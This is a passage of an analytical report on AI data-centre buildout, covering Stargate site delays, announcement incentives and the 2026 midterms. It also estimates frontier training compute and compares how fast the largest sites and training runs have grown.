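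Oracle could start before the pipeline opens by trucking in gas. It already does this at a site near Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). With trucks and a prompt air permit, a first building could still open in 2027, which would make SemiAnalysis's original date too pessimistic. But Oracle's date for the campus now looks very unlikely. If the site slips into 2029, about a quarter of the capacity planned at the seven Stargate sites will miss the programme's original deadline.

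Few sites face this many legal obstacles. Delays elsewhere have more ordinary causes, such as bad weather, late equipment and a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters. Inexperienced developers tend to allow too little time for these problems.

### Why companies announce early, or stay silent

Developers often gain by announcing data centres long before they can build them. MEED's analysts think technology companies made their huge announcements of 2025 partly to raise capital. A newcomer also needs publicity to find a tenant. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a 400-megawatt campus in Texas, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a customer and a developer.

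Large targets can also help a lab with suppliers and politicians. A chip maker has more reason to reserve production for a buyer that plans to grow tenfold. Equipment makers increasingly want deposits, however, and 10–15% is now standard for on-site power systems. Politicians like to announce investment and jobs, and OpenAI traces Stargate's ten gigawatts to an announcement at the White House. A lab may also hope that a big target will attract researchers, who need chips for their experiments.

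A company that misses its target usually faces few consequences, because it has no duty to update its forecast if it warned investors properly. Requesting electricity was cheap in Texas. In April 2026, the grid operator there was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Speculative requests slowed after the state began asking for proof of control over the site and a study fee of at least $100,000.

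Other builders have good reasons to say nothing. Publicity can raise opposition before they have secured permits. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that developers increasingly withdraw proposals before the local vote to keep opponents elsewhere from citing a public defeat, then move to a friendlier place. Large cloud companies hold land at several locations and can abandon one without announcing it.

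Secrecy about projects distorts the statistics in both directions. A database built from announcements includes newcomers with no customers but may miss cloud companies that are already building, so it will overstate the industry's rate of delay. It will also miss projects abandoned before they were announced, and so understate cancellations.

### The November 2026 elections

Local opposition became a national issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. Democrats won by a landslide, and many of them had voiced concern about data centres, according to ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026). Voters also opposed data-centre development in nearly all the local ballot contests with complete counts.

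OpenAI responded on 5 November by publishing new policies for its sites, which it had begun to call "compute campuses", and promising to listen to communities (Combs, *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result*, 2026). The next day its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that OpenAI would keep investing and building relationships with communities "so we can get the compute we need" (Reuters, *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*, 2026).

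That same day, Radar Digital reported that the company was discussing whether to revise the capacity it expected in 2027, because new restrictions could threaten its permits. Friar promised to keep building but gave no figure for 2027, so the report doesn't contradict that promise. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a revision.

The elections will probably affect 2028 and later years more than 2027. A ban on new approvals wouldn't stop sites that already have permits, and because construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, few sites not started by November could have opened in 2027 anyway. Texas matters most, because Epoch AI tracks more large AI sites there than in any other state and the next governor has promised to freeze approvals. Three of the seven Stargate sites are in Texas, with 4.4 gigawatts of planned facility power, of which only Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts are close to complete.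 The projects most exposed in the short run are those that put up buildings before securing power, as Oracle did in New Mexico.

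## What the claims imply for training compute

AI labs plan to train their next models at the largest new sites, so a site that opens late or shrinks can limit how large those training runs get. An announced number of chips gives a rough upper limit on a run:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The H100's peak speed at 16 bits is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If 100,000 of them run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the result is

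100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million = about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A cluster of 10,000 H100s would perform a tenth of that. By Epoch AI's figures for power and speed, a gigawatt of IT power can run about 478,000 GB200s. These match the speed of 1.21 million H100s and could perform almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time.

| 90 days at 40% utilisation | H100-equivalents | FLOP at 16 bits | FLOP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
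| 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Abilene in early 2026 (two buildings) | 253,000 | 7.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| One gigawatt of GB200s | 1.21 million | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2 in October 2026 | 1.475 million | 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |

The last column is optimistic because utilisation usually falls at 8 bits. Some of the work still needs a more precise format, and the network between the chips doesn't get any faster.

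Utilisation of 40% is fairly high, even at 16 bits. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for the main stage of training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. At those rates, 100,000 chips would perform between 1.2 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, because the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for that stage in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

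Labs can also train for longer than 90 days. Epoch AI finds that frontier language models' training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It puts the economic limit at around nine months, because a lab that starts later with better chips and methods can still finish ahead. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Training for nine months would triple every figure in the table, but a lab can make that gain only once.

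### Where the rest of the compute goes

The formula gives a ceiling because it assumes that every chip works on one job without interruption, and large jobs are interrupted often. In its 2024 technical report on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. Labs limit the lost work by regularly saving the model's state and restarting from the last copy. Despite the interruptions, Meta kept its job doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

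Serving users and running experiments use far more compute than failures do. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Research and development made up 60% of this spending, and most of that probably went to experiments, data generation and models that Anthropic never released.

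The best evidence on how much research compute goes to final training runs comes from three other companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they sold shares in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

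Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's figures fit that expectation, but Z.ai's don't. The share of MiniMax's research compute used for final runs falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but each used less than a quarter of its research compute for final runs.

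OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on its final training runs in 2024, about 7% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $500 million buys 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is only slightly more than the 90-day run on 100,000 H100s would use, and it was split among several models.

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could perform 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. If the same 7% went to final training runs, all of the year's final runs together would use roughly 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The true figure could be higher, because Denain and Wu measured the share of spending, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do. OpenAI could also choose to use a larger share of its compute for one big model.

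Sharing sites and renting out chips further reduce the maximum compute a lab can use for training. Epoch AI lists Microsoft and OpenAI as users of both Fairwater sites. xAI could reach the Colossus 2 figure in the table only if its tenants gave up their chips for three months.

### Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-5.5

xAI has come closest to using a whole announced cluster for one model. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. As of mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100s and H200s for most of the first half of that year, enough for 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Grok 4 would therefore have needed the whole site for 72 days at 40% utilisation, or longer if reinforcement learning made up much of the run.

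Such estimates are too imprecise to show exactly how much of the site xAI used. Epoch AI usually calculates training compute from a model's size and the amount of training data. When a lab publishes neither, Epoch sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3 Opus, and it labels many of the results "low-precision".

In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, on GB200 systems, but it gave no compute figure. Only two of the site's eight buildings were running before then, the second since late December. Together they could perform 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits if utilisation did not fall. If training had started in the first building in September, the total could have been up to 50% higher. So if OpenAI used every chip in both buildings for three months, GPT-5.5 took between 1.6 and 3 times as much compute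 as Grok 4. If it used half of them, the two runs may have been about the same size.

The two buildings held about 15% of the H100-equivalents in OpenAI's fleet at the time, and using them for three months would take less than 4% of the fleet's annual compute. Anyone who took Altman's million GPUs as the size of the next training cluster would have overestimated it roughly tenfold.

A bigger run doesn't guarantee a better model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked methods its rivals had found through experiments. If they were right, the compute labs use outside the final run also improves the model, and forecasts based only on the size of the largest run leave out that effect.

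### DeepSeek-V3 and the opposite mistake

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. Many readers took the 2,048 chips for the company's whole fleet and the $5.6 million for everything it had spent on the model. In late January 2025, as investors questioned whether AI labs needed so many chips, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

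DeepSeek had made a narrower claim. Its report said that the cost excluded earlier research and experiments, and it didn't say how many other chips the company had. That January, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including slower versions made for China, with servers worth about $1.6 billion. On that estimate, the V3 cluster made up about 4% of those GPUs.

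The cost of the run itself is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns) for each token, or piece of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do that in the reported 54 days of main training if they ran at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chips' peak speed is higher, so they ran at only about 17% of that peak.

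If the final run took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek would have spent between $25 million and $60 million on research compute for V3. That is still low by American standards, but up to ten times the widely quoted cost of the final run.

### How fast sites and training runs have grown

In April 2025 Pilz and colleagues measured the growth of leading AI supercomputers, using data on 57 systems that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Performance rose 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose 1.6-fold. Power needs grew more slowly than performance because energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year.

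Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found faster growth since August 2024, at 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for electrical power. Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster than either, at fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), with costs rising 3.5-fold a year.

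| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of leading systems, at 16 bits | 2.5× | 2019–2025 |
| Their number of chips | 1.6× | 2019–2025 |
| Their hardware cost | 1.9× | 2019–2025 |
| Their power | 2.0× | 2019–2025 |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3× | August 2024 to June 2026 |
| IT power of the largest site | 2.3× | Mid-2024 to September 2026 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
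| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |

Longer runs explain much of why training compute grows faster than the largest sites. If the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year and runs last 1.4 times as long each year, training compute can grow 4.6-fold a year. Labs have also moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and they can use more of each machine for one job. All these sources of growth except larger sites will run out, because a lab can't use more than the whole machine, and each step to a less precise number format makes training harder.

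The fivefold trend is also less certain for recent models. Its 90% interval is narrow, at four- to sixfold, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The largest known training run is nearly a year and a half old, and labs have probably done larger ones since without disclosing them.

If the largest training run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would now take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A lab could complete that run in four months on a gigawatt of GB200s at 16-bit precision. By the end of 2028, the same trend would require more than 10²⁹ FLOP. The Shackelford County site, one of the largest planned for that date, would fall short even under generous assumptions. Running all its projected 4.2 million H100-equivalents for nine months at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation would provide about 8 × 10²⁸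 FLOP.

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030, when the leading system would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. They thought companies could find the chips and the money but saw power as the main constraint, because 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses.

So far, power demand has grown faster than the trend of doubling every year. Starting from the 300 megawatts that Colossus 1 needed in March 2025, that trend gives about 950 megawatts for October 2026, when Colossus 2 needed roughly 1,680 megawatts at full load. But xAI relied on its own turbines, and doing that would be much harder at 9 gigawatts.

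### Announced sites against the trend lines

Comparing announced sites with both trends shows how far into the future the announcements are useful. In the table, the seven-month trend starts from 93,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, the value on Epoch AI's fitted line. The nine-month trend is extrapolated back from Pilz and colleagues' 2030 projection, which is equivalent to 20 million H100s. The New Mexico figure assumes the same computing power per gigawatt as Shackelford County.

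| Date | Largest site on current plans | H100-equivalents | Seven-month trend | Nine-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Colossus 2, running | 1.5 million | 1.3 million | 0.7 million |
| March 2027 | Colossus 2 | 2.1 million | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| End of 2027 | Cedar Rapids | 2.3 million | 5.3 million | 2.2 million |
| End of 2028 | New Mexico | about 5 million | 18 million | 5.5 million |
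| End of 2029 | Hyperion | 5.2 million | 58 million | 14 million |

Until next spring, the plans follow the faster trend. In June 2026 Cottier expected a pause, with no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. But Colossus 2 kept growing, so the pause has been milder than that forecast suggests. Epoch AI had expected the site to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and by late October it had a third more than that.

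Cottier also expected a return to the seven-month trend in late 2027 or early 2028, which now looks unlikely. That forecast depended on Cedar Rapids and Hyperion. Epoch AI has since cut its projected size for Cedar Rapids. It had projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents for Hyperion in January 2028, and its November summary of trends still included that figure, but its later page on Hyperion implies only about 2.8 million at the end of 2028.

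The plans for the end of 2028 match the slower trend almost exactly if nothing is delayed. The largest sites have typically opened some months late, though, and the New Mexico campus will probably slip into 2029. Shackelford County would then be the largest site, about a quarter below the slower trend. If it also opened six months late, it would have 4.2 million when the trend had reached almost 9 million.

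The last row is a poor guide to what companies will build by the end of 2029, because they haven't announced most of it yet. A gigawatt-scale site takes only about two years to build, and a list of announced sites from February 2025 would have left out Colossus 2. The list for 2029 also leaves out Colossus 3, which has no completion date. If xAI finished all 6 gigawatts by the end of 2029, the site's 13 million H100-equivalents would nearly reach the slower trend.

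So far, announcements have predicted near-term capacity slightly better than extrapolation has. Pilz and colleagues' trend gave half the capacity that the largest site had in October 2026. Crusoe's plan for 400,000 Blackwell GPUs at Abilene was right about the size, and Epoch AI's date for a gigawatt there was four months too early. The comparison is a little unfair to extrapolation, because Epoch AI made its forecast seven months after Pilz and colleagues, when satellite images could already show the buildings.

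The best forecast for the next two years is probably the list of sites under construction, with about half a year added to each date. After that, the slower trend is a better guide than either the list or the seven-month trend. Cottier's estimate rests on ten observations over less than two years. When Cottier varied the data to reflect their uncertainty, the growth rate ranged from 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year, a difference that compounds to elevenfold after three years.

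### Ten gigawatts at many sites

OpenAI's ten contracted gigawatts don't form one training system. The seven Stargate sites that Epoch AI surveyed are in five states, and the largest, in New Mexico, would have 1.75 gigawatts of IT power. If a model has to train at one site, that site's capacity limits the training run. OpenAI also needs much of the ten gigawatts to serve users and run experiments.

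However, labs have already trained models across more than one cluster. Google did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training over several locations to get around power limits.

In the simplest method, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. After every step, the sites exchange gradients, which are the corrections to the model's parameters calculated at each site, and all apply the average. For a model with two trillion parameters, the gradients take up 4 terabytes at 16 bits. If a step lasts ten seconds, each site must send about 3.2 terabits a second. One pair of modern optical fibres can carry several times that, so distance alone doesn't rule the method out. But larger models need more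 fibre, and a fault at one site can stall the others.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because most of the chips generate attempts at tasks. These chips only need to send back text and scores and occasionally receive an updated model. As labs put more of their training compute into reinforcement learning, the size of the largest site matters less.

Stargate's two neighbouring Texan campuses, Abilene and Shackelford County, are natural candidates for a shared training run. Together they would have about 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, close to the slower trend for a single system. If all seven Stargate sites matched Shackelford County's efficiency, they would have around 18 million, the number a single site would need to keep up with the seven-month trend. A run on the full ten gigawatts is very unlikely, because OpenAI would have to stop using those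 chips for anything else. A run across two or three sites is much more plausible.

Once labs can train across sites, the growth of their total computing power matters more than the size of the largest single data center. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year and Anthropic's compute bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

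The supply of chips is growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, so the leading labs can keep up this pace only by taking a larger share. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as chip production. For the labs to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

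Training compute will therefore probably grow more slowly in the late 2020s than the fivefold trend suggests. If runs stop getting longer around 2027, and the compute available for them grows about threefold a year, the largest run at the end of 2028 would use around 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is less than half of what the fivefold trend gives, but still about 90 times the training compute of Grok 4. The Abilene and Shackelford County sites could together complete such a run in about four and a half months at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, if both were finished on time and OpenAI used them for nothing else.
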